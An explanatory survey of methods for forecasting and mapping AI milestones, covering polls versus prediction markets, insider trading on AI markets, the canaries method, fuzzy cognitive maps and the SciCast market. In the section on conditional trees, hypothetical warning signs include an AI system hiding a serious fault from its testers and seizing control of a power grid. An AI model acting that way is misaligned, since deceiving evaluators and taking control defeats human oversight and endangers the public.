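In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), which Atanasov also led, reports the main experiment comparing polls with markets. More than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to auction markets or polls, forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Leaderboards ranked market participants by earnings and poll participants by Brier score. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's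 *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and adjusted the result for calibration. Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20 percent. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time, which is encouraging for forecasting distant AI milestones.

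Forecasters were assigned at random, so the better ones could not choose to join the polls. The comparison was still not perfectly even, because members of poll teams could talk to one another while traders worked alone, and nobody traded real money. Atanasov acknowledges that thousands of traders with large sums at stake might have done better. Daily averaging may also have helped the polls a little, because it rewards overstated forecasts and so gave poll members, but not traders, a reason to exaggerate.

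The 2024 study made the comparison fairer to the markets by using the automatic trader. It compared markets and team polls on 136 questions, with both superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. The table gives average Brier scores, in a version that allows for ordered answers.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

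The polls were again slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using superforecasters reduced error by about 21 percent, even though their groups were less than a third of the size. A simple average of the superforecasters' answers beat the most sophisticated combination of everyone else's by 15 percent. Many superforecasters had themselves chosen between markets and polls, so the comparison in the bottom row is weaker than the one above it.

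Markets do better against simple surveys. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pools four projects in which researchers guessed whether 103 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Market prices were on the right side of 50 percent for 75 of the findings, and survey averages for 68. This fits the 2017 result, in which markets beat a plain average and lost only to a weighted one. An organiser without track records for weighting forecasts may therefore do at least as well with a market as with a simple survey.

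*Research Summary: Prediction Polling* reports that when the Good Judgment Project asked traders to state probabilities as well as trade, combining the two sources gave more accurate forecasts than using either alone.

### Markets on AI questions

Thin trading is a particular problem for the questions needed to map AI development. Many people will bet on which company releases the next model, but few on whether robots can recover from dropping a cup. Technicalities and colleagues were 85 percent confident that polls outperform markets under the conditions at the time, including low trading volumes and small subsidies.

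An automatic trader keeps such a market open, but the organiser has to choose $b$, which determines how far a purchase moves the price. If $b$ is 250, buying 100 shares moves the price from $50 to about $60. If $b$ is 25, the same purchase moves it to $98, so one enthusiast could set the forecast. A high $b$ prevents this but makes it expensive for a well-informed person to correct a bad price. In the tournament, each trader started with $10,000, and spending all of it on one new question would have moved the price only from $50 to about $66.

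Questions that take years to resolve also tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AI reaches some milestone, and traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is then worth about 68 cents today, so even someone certain of the milestone should pay no more than that. Someone who thinks the chance is 60 percent should buy "yes" only below 41 cents, and should buy "no" only if "yes" costs more than 73 cents. Between those prices this person has no reason to trade, so the price could settle almost anywhere in that range. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines one remedy, paying traders interest on the money they have committed. An interest rate of 4 percent would eliminate the gap between the two prices in this example.

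Disputes over settlement distort prices in a similar way. If traders see an 80 percent chance that AI will reach a milestone, and a 75 percent chance that the judges will agree if it does, the contract is worth 60 cents on the dollar. A reader who takes the price as a forecast of AI progress will underestimate the chance by 20 percentage points. When Metaculus closed its Loebner Prize question as ambiguous in 2025, forecasters lost only their time. In a market on whether a model would pass 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026, the choice of software would have determined who got all the money.

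Prediction markets on AI have already seen suspected insider trading. In December 2025 a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, as Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the traders had inside information.

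A wider analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected inside trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* says these trades depended on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The firm looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which would also flag some people who were merely lucky.

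OpenAI has since confirmed at least one case. It banned employees from betting with confidential information and then fired one who had done so, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses and found that few had explicit rules. In May 2026 the US Department of Justice charged a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million from trades on the company's unreleased search rankings, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*.

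Insider trading helps forecasting because people who know the answer push the market price towards it. But Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* argues that large trading firms won't take the other side of a bet if they suspect an insider is making it, and without those firms there is less trading. An employee with a large bet on a release date might also try to change the date.

Even an accurate market price would be of limited use for mapping AI development. A jump in the price of "new model by 13 December" suggests that somebody knows something about a company's schedule, but nobody can learn from it what the model can do or which earlier achievement made it possible. In a poll that asks for reasons, an engineer can at least explain the parts that aren't confidential.

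## Drawing the map of which milestones lead to which

To turn a list of forecasts into a causal map, people have to judge which achievements help bring about others, not just which will come first. Computers beat the world champion at chess in 1997 and a top player at Go in 2016, but the chess program's methods contributed little to the Go program, so a map should have no strong arrow from chess to Go.

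### From a list to arrows

A group mapping the route to a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's house might work like this.

1. Participants name candidate milestones, such as "grips fragile objects", "handles cups without breaking them", "recovers after dropping something" and "learns a new appliance by watching".
2. The organisers merge duplicates. Gripping fragile objects and handling cups are probably the same milestone, but the people who proposed them should confirm this.
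3. Participants propose arrows. A useful test is to ask whether a halt in progress on one milestone would delay the other.
4. They argue over the proposals. One person thinks a robot must grip well before it can recover from a drop. Another replies that it could sweep up the pieces and take a new cup. If they can't agree, the group votes.
5. They look for points on which many others depend.

The group also has to agree on what an arrow from one milestone to another means. It might mean that progress on the first makes the second more likely, or that the second is impossible without the first. If it means the latter, a single well-documented case of reaching the second milestone without the first disproves the arrow.

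### The canaries method

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone use "canaries" to mean milestones that warn of much larger advances to come, as the birds once warned miners of poisonous gas. They thought surveys that ask experts for dates gave little help in finding canaries, because such surveys don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Their method is to have experts name milestones, bring experts together to draw arrows from each milestone to those it leads to, and pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows as canaries.

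They tried part of this on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science. The others included three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians and a specialist in animal cognition.

Nobody has been trained to know the route to human-level AI, but researchers who work with neural networks every day know where those networks fail. So the interviewers asked about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies modern AI. One opening question was "what do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" They turned each limitation into a milestone. For example, if an expert said that networks couldn't keep learning as new data came in, they added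 "continual learning" to the list.

This produced 34 milestones. Some are fairly concrete, such as answering open-ended questions about an image. Others, such as common sense and conscious perception, would be very hard to write resolution criteria for. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms, and they warn that several milestones may be the same thing under different names. They put three closely related milestones, representation, variable binding and disentanglement, at a single point on the map.

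The two researchers drew the arrows themselves. In the full method, small groups of experts from different fields would each draw a map. The organisers would then keep what the maps had in common and settle the rest by discussion and voting. The published map therefore combines 25 people's views on what AI lacked with two people's views on how the milestones connect. An arrow means that progress on one milestone makes progress on the other more likely. The arrows have no weights, and none shows one ability holding back another.

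Cremer and Whittlestone give reasons for the arrows around one milestone, flexible memory. A system with flexible memory can store knowledge in a form that it can retrieve, update and use in new tasks.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| From compact representations to flexible memory | Raw input is too bulky to store, so a system must first compress it |
| From flexible memory to reinterpreting data | The system must find and alter what it stored earlier |
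| From flexible memory to learning from changing data, and to continual learning | The system must revise old data as new data comes in |
| From flexible memory to coping with "brittle" environments, where feedback is slow and unclear | The system must remember what it did long before the reward arrived |
| From flexible memory to reasoning by analogy | Comparing two situations requires recalling the earlier one |

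The 2020 map had two canaries, flexible memory and symbol-like representation. Symbol-like representation is the ability to break input into separate, abstract parts and recombine them, and Cremer and Whittlestone thought it underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. *Artificial Canaries* (2021) added a third canary, the ability to work with things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

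Counting arrows is an unreliable way to choose canaries because the count depends on how finely the list divides the milestones. "Learning from changing data" and "continual learning" have almost the same definition, and Cremer and Whittlestone give the same reason for the arrows connecting flexible memory to each. Merging the two milestones would leave flexible memory with one fewer arrow, even though nothing about AI would have changed.

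The later paper, reprinted as a book chapter (Cremer and Whittlestone 2024, *Artificial Canaries*), partly addresses this by also counting bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is a point on the only route to an important milestone, so it can be a canary even if it has a single outgoing arrow.

The 2021 paper also sketches how the method could apply to election manipulation. Organisers would first ask people who run online influence campaigns what technical problems hold them back. If they said that voters stop talking once they notice they are chatting with a bot, specialists in language technology and language development would map the milestones towards more convincing bots. Sentiment analysis, software's ability to recognise the feelings expressed in a text, might be a canary on that map. Cremer and Whittlestone invented this example to explain the method and did not carry out the interviews.

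They acknowledge several limits to the method. A large and varied group should find more of the relevant milestones but will struggle to agree on one map. Machine learning researchers may overrate their own specialities, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. Poorly understood milestones will probably turn out to have several parts, and redrawing them could change which points count as canaries. The map has no timescale, so a canary might leave too little time to prepare for the larger advance. A good map could also speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

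Cremer and Whittlestone still prefer an imperfect map to none. Researchers already rely on an unwritten map when they choose one project over another, and writing it down lets other people criticise it. Cremer and Whittlestone expect a structured exercise to be wrong less often than scattered individual guesses. That is plausible, but they had no results to support it and say that only trials can show how accurate the method is.

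### Scenario network mapping

Scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed in his doctoral research, starts with a group instead of separate interviews. About 20 people meet in workshops over several days and produce 30 to 50 linked scenarios, whereas traditional scenario planning usually produces two to eight. *From scenario planning to scenario network mapping* (List, 2007) lists the traditional methods as expert scenarios, standardised scenarios and scenarios built around critical uncertainties. In the new method, each scenario forms part of a pathway, as a separate journal article explains (List, 2007).

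Gruetzemacher and Paradice preferred this technique for mapping human-level AI because of its "holonic principle", under which every scenario is both a whole made of smaller parts and a part of something larger. For example, the scenario "an AI system does a company's accounts for a year unaided" belongs to a larger scenario in which offices employ few clerks, and contains smaller ones, such as reading a crumpled invoice and noticing that a figure is missing. A group can therefore add detail in one place without redrawing the whole map.

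The method has two drawbacks for AI. Planners normally use it for the forces around a technology, such as markets and the pace of research in related fields, rather than for the technology's own components. Gruetzemacher and Paradice acknowledge this but think it would suit AI anyway. The method is also slow, because fifty scenarios make 1,225 pairs and discussing each pair for two minutes would take about 41 hours. Workshop participants therefore concentrate on clusters of scenarios, so a missing arrow may only mean that nobody considered that link.

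### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map turns the drawing into a calculation. Each point has a value between 0 and 1 for how far it is present, and each arrow has a weight, usually between −1 and 1, for how strongly one point affects another. A computer then updates all the points together, again and again, until the values settle or start repeating. A common form of the rule is

$$x_i(t+1) = f\left(\sum_j w_{ji}\,x_j(t)\right)$$

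where $x_i(t)$ is the value of point $i$ in round $t$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the arrow from point $j$ to point $i$, and $f$ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

This example uses three milestones from the canaries map and invented weights. Flexible memory affects continual learning with a weight of 0.8 and coping with brittle environments with a weight of 0.3. Continual learning affects coping with brittle environments with a weight of 0.5. Holding flexible memory at 1 and starting the other two at 0 simulates a breakthrough in memory. In this example, $f$ replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0.

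| Round | Flexible memory | Continual learning | Coping with brittle environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In round 2, the last column is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. More than half of the effect on brittle environments comes through continual learning, which the direct arrow does not show.

These maps can also contain loops. If experience in brittle environments helps continual learning in return, with a weight of 0.5, the values rise for a few more rounds and settle at 1 and 0.8.

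The values are not probabilities, and the rounds do not correspond to years. The results also depend heavily on $f$. Many people use an S-shaped curve, $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives 0.5 when nothing is acting on a point. With that curve and the original three arrows, moving memory from 0 to 1 raises the value for brittle environments only from 0.56 to 0.66, whereas in the example it rose from 0 to 0.7. Both versions support the conclusion that memory helps, but neither reliably measures how much.

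Cremer and Whittlestone left the weights off their own map. They think that for very broad questions, numbers may add little and give a false sense of certainty. Weights make more sense in a narrow field with plenty of evidence. Gruetzemacher and Paradice like that these maps can combine experts' opinions with economic and technical indicators.

### Which steps can go online

Most of this work can be done without meeting in person. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend interviewing experts, which organisers can do by video, and then surveying a much larger group to check which milestones people widely accept. Software can flag possible duplicate milestones, collect votes on the arrows between them and run the calculations for a fuzzy cognitive map. Once organisers have identified canaries on the map, they can track them on a forecasting platform such as Metaculus.

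Combining weights online is simple but needs a rule for blanks. When two experts give an arrow weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a third leaves it blank, the average is 0.5 if the blank means "I don't know" and 0.33 if it means "no effect", so the form should offer both answers.

The argument over which milestones lead to which is harder to move online. In a workshop, people can point at a cluster, rearrange it and see at once who objects. An online group needs some structure to replace this. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), funded by a US intelligence research agency, is one attempt to provide it. It uses a form of Delphi to help a group build a Bayesian network, a causal diagram with probabilities attached.

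### Asking a crowd about pairs

*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking many people about one pair of items at a time and assembling the map from their answers, so that no one has to draw the whole map. A neuroscientist could then judge the arrows involving memory and skip those involving robot hands.

Mapping which milestones lead to which suits a large online panel. The 34 milestones from the canaries interviews make 561 pairs, too many for one person to consider carefully. But if each of LEAP's 339 experts judged 20 pairs, every pair would get about 12 answers.

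Lin and colleagues describe two ways to word the question. An edge question asks whether one thing directly influences another, with possible answers of 1 (yes), −1 (the influence runs the other way) and 0 (no direct influence). An ordering question asks people to rate, from −10 to 10, how strongly they believe that one thing influences another, directly or indirectly. In the paper's medical example, smoking causes breathlessness through lung disease, so a well-informed person would answer 0 to the edge question about smoking and breathlessness but give a high rating to the ordering question.

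Edge answers give more detail about the map, but ordering answers usually take fewer questions and work better when people are unsure or partly wrong. For AI milestones, it is probably safer to start with ordering, because few people can say whether memory helps with brittle environments directly or only through continual learning.

Answers will conflict, and Lin and colleagues compare two ways to combine them. The first is to work out a map for each person and then merge the maps, which loses information about how sure people were. The second is to pool all the answers to each question and estimate together how hard the question was and how reliable each person is. This makes better use of people who know only part of the subject, but it takes more computing.

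Majority voting on separate pairs can also produce a loop that nobody believes in. Take three experts and three milestones, A, B and C.

| Expert | Order from upstream to downstream |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose two of three experts place milestone A before B, two place B before C, and two place C before A. Each expert's ordering is consistent, but arrows drawn by majority vote form a loop. To avoid this, the organiser can use the answers to estimate a single score for each milestone, with higher scores for earlier milestones, and allow arrows only from higher scores to lower ones.

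AI development has some feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers build better AI. A map of dated events can show these loops without a circle. For example, one arrow can run from "AI writes most of a lab's code" to "research speeds up", and another from there to a later, more capable system.

The evidence for the crowd method is limited so far. Lin and colleagues recruited 20 people online to judge pairs of items from a small textbook network about lung disease, which has eight items and eight arrows. Participants saw descriptions of the items but not the correct network. Their confidence varied greatly, and they agreed much more on some questions than on others. Lin and colleagues use the survey to show how much contributors differ, and do not report whether the participants' combined answers recovered the correct network.

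The paper used only simulations to test whether the causal order could be recovered. Five artificial experts (one good, three moderate and one poor) compared pairs of items from networks of 37 and 100 items. Simple averaging of their answers recovered much of the correct order, though 20 comparisons were too few for the larger network and 100 worked much better. On the smaller network, giving the more accurate experts more weight made the order clearer. But the simulated experts' mistakes may be easier to average out than those of real people, who often share a misconception because they have read the same papers.

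Lin and colleagues suggest repeating questions, rewording them and looking for contradictory answers, so the organiser can give unreliable people less weight. These checks catch carelessness better than they catch a consistent mistake that everyone shares. They also cite a study in which roughly 100 people built a causal network of 394 items about lung disease, so size alone is no obstacle. Researchers can compare that network with a known answer, which they can't do for a map of future AI.

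### A map of the arguments about AI risk

The most ambitious map of this kind covers disagreements about AI more than technical milestones. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) sets out the main hypotheses and uncertainties in debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and how they depend on one another. It extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using a literature review and discussions with experts.

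The collaborators divided the map into parts and published them as a series of online posts inviting criticism. The parts covered the paths to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly AI might improve, how AI systems might fail, and what safety research could do about those failures. This division let several people work on one large map without gathering for a workshop. The software, Analytica, can also store probability estimates, but at the time of the posts, editing the full model required an expensive licence. Readers could easily comment on the map, but few could edit it as they would a wiki.

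### When progress bypasses the map

The main objection to all these maps is that AI may advance through a general method that produces many abilities at once. Experts may correctly list what AI lacks and still be wrong to assume that researchers will fill the gaps one by one. The experts interviewed for the canaries map disagreed about this. Some thought larger networks with more data and computing power might develop skills such as reasoning and planning without new insights, while others thought essential ideas were missing.

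What has happened since favours the first group. The milestones have no resolution criteria, so the verdicts below are matters of judgment.

| Milestones on the list | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension, answering questions about images | Reached |
| Mathematical reasoning, including finding proofs | Reached |
| Common sense, analogy, applying learning from one field to another | Largely reached in language tasks, harder to judge in physical ones |
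| Flexible memory, continual learning | Partly reached: systems can keep and reuse notes, but the underlying networks usually stay fixed between training runs |
| Learning efficiently from little data | Partly reached: models can pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than any person could read |
| Conscious perception | No accepted test |

Large language models reached the milestones in the first two rows largely through general training on huge amounts of data. Nobody had to solve symbol-like representation as a separate problem first, although the map showed it as a foundation for both grammar and mathematics. The networks may have developed something like it internally, but a government waiting for a visible breakthrough in symbol-like representation would have had little warning of the other milestones.

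The arrows from flexible memory have held up better. Continual learning has lagged along with memory, as the map implies. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments, with the adapter that preserved its reasoning. This single benchmark result fits the arrow from memory to coping with brittle environments.

One reply to the objection is that a general method can also be a point on the map. Cremer and Whittlestone's own examples of past breakthroughs include two methods, multi-layered learning and stochastic gradient descent (a technique for training networks), which led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Most of the points on their map, however, are abilities. If the interviewers had also asked what might remove several limitations at once, "much larger networks trained on much more data" could have been the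 point with the most outgoing arrows.

A group can also correct its map as evidence comes in. If AI reaches three milestones before the one they supposedly depend on, the arrows from it are probably wrong or much weaker than people thought. Experts can update an online map every few months, whereas the record of a single workshop stays fixed.

This reply is reasonable, but if larger networks have an arrow to almost everything, the map shows that many advances are coming without showing which will arrive first. To work out the order, experts would have to judge how much more data and computing each ability needs, and whether some abilities, such as continual learning, also need a new idea.

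## Putting probabilities on the map

An arrow from "remembers what it learned last month" to "runs a small business unaided" shows that progress on memory helps, but not how much. An organiser can estimate the size of the effect with conditional forecasts, by asking how likely the business milestone is if AI reaches the memory milestone and how likely it is otherwise.

### A chain of three milestones

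Suppose a map has three milestones in a row:

- **A:** by the end of 2028, an AI system can reliably use what it learned a month earlier.
- **B:** by the end of 2030, an AI system has run a small business for a year unaided.
- **C:** by the end of 2032, 10,000 businesses have no human managers.

An expert answers five questions about them.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is A? | 60 percent |
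| How likely is B if A happens? | 70 percent |
| How likely is B if A doesn't happen? | 20 percent |
| How likely is C if B happens? | 50 percent |
| How likely is C if B doesn't happen? | 10 percent |

These answers determine the overall chances of B and C:

$$P(B) = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

$$P(C) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

If A happens, B rises to 70 percent and C rises to 38 percent (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1). If 2028 ends without A, B falls to 20 percent and C to 18 percent. The news about memory changes the forecast for B much more than the forecast for C, because C can fail even if B succeeds and has a small chance of happening without B.

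The calculation for C assumes that A affects C only through B. Once we know whether an AI system has run a business, learning about its memory would not change our estimate of C. This assumption may be wrong, because good memory might also make banks more willing to lend to businesses that AI runs. If C had a 60 percent chance when both A and B had happened, and the other answers stayed the same, learning that A had happened should raise the probability of C to 45 percent instead of 38. The organiser would then have to draw an arrow from A to C and ask about C under all four combinations of A and B.

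Each extra arrow pointing to a yes-or-no milestone doubles the number of conditional forecasts that milestone needs. A milestone with $k$ incoming arrows needs $2^k$ forecasts, so three arrows mean eight and ten mean 1,024. If none of the 34 milestones on the canaries map had more than three incoming arrows, 272 forecasts would be enough, whereas a table of every combination of the 34 would have about 17 billion entries.

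One shortcut is to assume that each earlier milestone has an independent chance of bringing about the later one. If three milestones would do so with chances of 30, 40 and 50 percent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 79 percent. Experts then answer three questions instead of eight, or four if they also estimate the chance that the later milestone happens without any of them. But the shortcut fails when the earlier milestones are needed together, as when a robot must be able to both grip and see to make coffee.

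Online forms can check such answers as people enter them. If someone gives the five answers above and then puts B at 30 percent, they have contradicted themselves, and the form can prompt them to choose which number to change.

Combining several people's answers is harder. Suppose an optimist gives A a 90 percent chance, and B a 90 percent chance if A happens. A pessimist gives 10 percent for each, and both agree that B is impossible without A. Their forecasts for B are then 81 percent and 1 percent, which average 41 percent. If the organiser instead averages their answers to each question and then multiplies, the forecast for B is 50 percent of 50 percent, or 25 percent. This figure is lower because averaging each question separately ignores the fact that the person who is optimistic about A is also optimistic about B. It is usually better to calculate each person's forecast for the final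 event before averaging.

*Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (Twardy, 2018) cites a proof that no formula for combining beliefs can preserve every assumption of the form "A matters only through B" while also meeting other reasonable requirements, such as not letting one person dictate the result. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues) points out that a market avoids this problem because traders take turns changing a single shared set of probabilities.

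### SciCast, a market with links

Charles Twardy led the biggest attempt to build such a market, SciCast, at George Mason University in Virginia. The money came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US agency that had also run the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Its Forecasting Science and Technology programme, scheduled for June 2013 to June 2015, aimed to forecast technical milestones by combining the judgments of many experts. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* gives a target of about 10,000 experts forecasting some 1,000 events a year. They might predict the price of Google Glass or the date of the first working graphene nano-antenna.

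The site opened to the public in January 2014. It replaced DAGGRE, a market on world events where the same group first used Robin Hanson's design for linked bets. Hanson's launch notice, *Announcing*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a system rebuilt to handle ten times as many users and questions as DAGGRE.

In an ordinary prediction market, each question has its own price, and when news affects several questions, traders have to update each price themselves. SciCast stored its probabilities in a Bayesian network, so a trade on one question could automatically change the prices of others.

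The table shows how three different trades would move the chain of AI milestones.

| Trade | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| Raise A to 80 percent | 80 percent | 60 percent | 34 percent |
| Raise B to 60 percent | 65 percent | 60 percent | 34 percent |
| Raise "B if A happens" from 70 to 80 percent | 60 percent | 56 percent | 32 percent |

Raising B directly also raises A, because in the market a higher chance of an AI-run business counts as evidence that the memory problem is closer to being solved. A trader who has found a way to run a business without good memory should instead raise "B if A doesn't happen", which leaves A unchanged.

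Conditional trades pay out only if their condition comes true. The market uses the logarithmic rule that Hanson proposed for automatic traders. If the organiser sets $b$ at 100 points, a trader who raises "B if A happens" from 70 to 80 percent gets the following:

| Outcome | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 100 × ln(0.8/0.7) = 13.4 points |
| A happens but B doesn't | 100 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −40.5 points |
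| A doesn't happen | Nothing |

Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) explain in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule under which changing the chance of B given A leaves the chance of A unchanged. A specialist in business software can therefore bet on what AI systems with good memory would make possible without accidentally forecasting whether memory research will succeed.

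The computing was the hard part. Earlier markets of this kind stored a probability for every combination of answers, which limited them to about 20 linked yes-or-no questions. Twenty such questions have over a million combinations, and 40 have over a trillion. SciCast stored probabilities only for direct links between questions. Laskey and colleagues give an example with 18 environmental questions. One of them, on the volume of Arctic sea ice in September 2014, depended on two others about the ice's thickness and extent. A full table for all 18 would have needed more than 200 billion probabilities, while the network needed about 1,500.

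The software also had to hold back enough of each person's points to cover their possible losses, but no more than necessary. If someone raises "B if A happens" from 70 to 80 percent and lowers "B if A doesn't happen" from 20 to 10 percent, the worst losses on the two bets are 40.5 and 69.3 points. Only one of these losses can occur, because A either happens or it doesn't, so the software needs to hold back only 69.3 points rather than 109.8. An expert who wants to describe how the events on a whole map depend on one another makes many bets of this sort and would otherwise soon run out of points.

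Participants could add their own links, but a link that required a lot of extra computing came with a high minimum bet. This rule protected the servers, but it probably also discouraged people from adding links to questions that already had several, where each new link increases the computation most.

### What SciCast achieved

By Twardy's count, 10,000 participants entered 130,000 probabilities on 1,200 questions over 540 days, an average of 13 per person and about 240 a day.

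Twardy reports an average error of 0.3 on 619 completed questions, where zero is perfect and a coin toss would score 0.5. If the figure is a Brier score, which also gives 0.5 for answering "50 percent" every time, it is close to what someone could get just by knowing how often such events happen. For example, if a fifth of the events on a list occur, a person who answers "20 percent" every time scores 0.32. IARPA says independent testers found SciCast up to 40 percent more accurate than existing benchmarks, but it doesn't identify the benchmarks, and "up to" means that 40 percent was the best result, not the typical one.

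Neither number separates the effect of the links from the effect of having a crowd. To separate them, the team would have needed to ask the same people the same questions in a market without links.

Twardy's total also combines conditional and ordinary forecasts, so we can't tell from it how much participants used the links. Many links probably received little attention. The 18 environmental questions needed about 83 probabilities each, while the average SciCast question received about 108 forecasts. Participants could have set each probability in a network that dense only about once, even if every forecast had been conditional and nobody had ever revised one. Most people presumably forecast a question's overall probability instead. New questions in such markets commonly start with every answer equally likely, whatever the answers to other questions, and a link with those starting values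 has no effect until somebody trades on it.

Getting people to take part took some effort. Hanson regretted at the launch that SciCast wasn't allowed to pay participants or offer prizes, but the team was later able to try both. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes did little. From November 2014 to March 2015, the team rewarded accuracy instead. The 15 most successful participants would get $2,250 each to spend at Amazon and the next 135 would get $225 each, about $64,000 in total. Twardy's slides list an error of 0.1 beside the word "prizes", but it is unclear whether this was the new error or the size of the improvement.

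SciCast stopped in June 2015, when its main funding from IARPA ended. The team hoped to reopen that autumn with another sponsor, but the site was still closed in January 2016. By 2018 only a small demonstration version remained.

One of SciCast's first questions was whether Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) reported the market's estimate as slightly over 50 percent, but the market closed two and a half years before the deadline. A network of AI milestones reaching to 2040 would face the same risk, so it needs an organiser who will still be there to resolve its questions, or at least a plan for someone else to take over.

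### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

SciCast's participants could link almost anything, and a map made that way may fill up with questions that are easy to ask. In the Forecasting Research Institute's method of conditional trees, an interviewer starts by picking a long-run outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and asking an expert for its probability. The expert then names an event in the next few years that would change that probability a lot, and says how likely the event is. The tree branches on whether the event happens. On each branch, the expert gives a new probability for the long-run outcome and looks for a later event that would change it again.

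A good question needs more than a shocking answer. Suppose someone puts the long-run risk at 10 percent and considers two possible warning signs.

| Warning sign | Chance of seeing it | Risk if seen | Risk if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system hides a serious fault from its testers | 20 percent | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| An AI system seizes control of a power grid | 1 percent | 60 percent | 9.5 percent |

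The power grid would cause the larger change, but it will almost certainly not happen, and its absence teaches this person very little. A simple measure of informativeness is the average squared change in the forecast:

$$V = P(X)\,[P(U \mid X) - P(U)]^2 + P(\text{not } X)\,[P(U \mid \text{not } X) - P(U)]^2$$

Here $U$ is the long-run outcome and $X$ is the warning sign. The hidden fault scores 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010, and the power grid scores about 0.0025. A question whose answer completely settled the long-run outcome would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the hidden fault earns about 11 percent of the maximum score and the power grid about 3 percent. The institute calls its own measure the value of information, and likewise calculates it from the chance of each answer and the forecasts that would follow.

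In 2024 the institute tried the method on AI risk. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, which produced 75 questions. It then used conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters to compare these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

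This large difference suggests that platforms' popular questions have little to do with the long-run issues people care about. But only eight people made the comparison, and they were predicting their own reactions. Someone may say that a hidden fault would triple their estimate of the risk, then find reasons to treat it as a special case when one is discovered. To check, an organiser could record people's conditional forecasts now and ask for their estimates again after the event.

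A question can also be informative to each person without bringing their views closer together, as the institute found in its 2023 exchange between sceptics and people concerned about AI.

### Splitting a scenario into indicators

Many outcomes that policymakers ask about are too loosely defined to forecast with a single question. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, developed a method for handling these on Foretell, a crowd-forecasting site it opened in 2020. Specialists break a scenario into the developments that would signal it and find a published figure to track each one. The crowd forecasts those figures. Analysts then compare the forecasts with projections from past data and combine the differences into an index.

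The figures below are invented to illustrate the scenario "AI takes over most bookkeeping". The typical miss is how far such projections have usually been from the actual result.

| Indicator for next year | Projection | Crowd's forecast | Typical miss | Signal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts for bookkeepers | 50,000 | 42,000 | 4,000 | +2.0 | 0.5 |
| Small firms paying for AI accounting software | 30 percent | 33 percent | 3 points | +1.0 | 0.3 |
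| Rise in bookkeepers' pay | 1 percent | 2 percent | 2 points | −0.5 | 0.2 |

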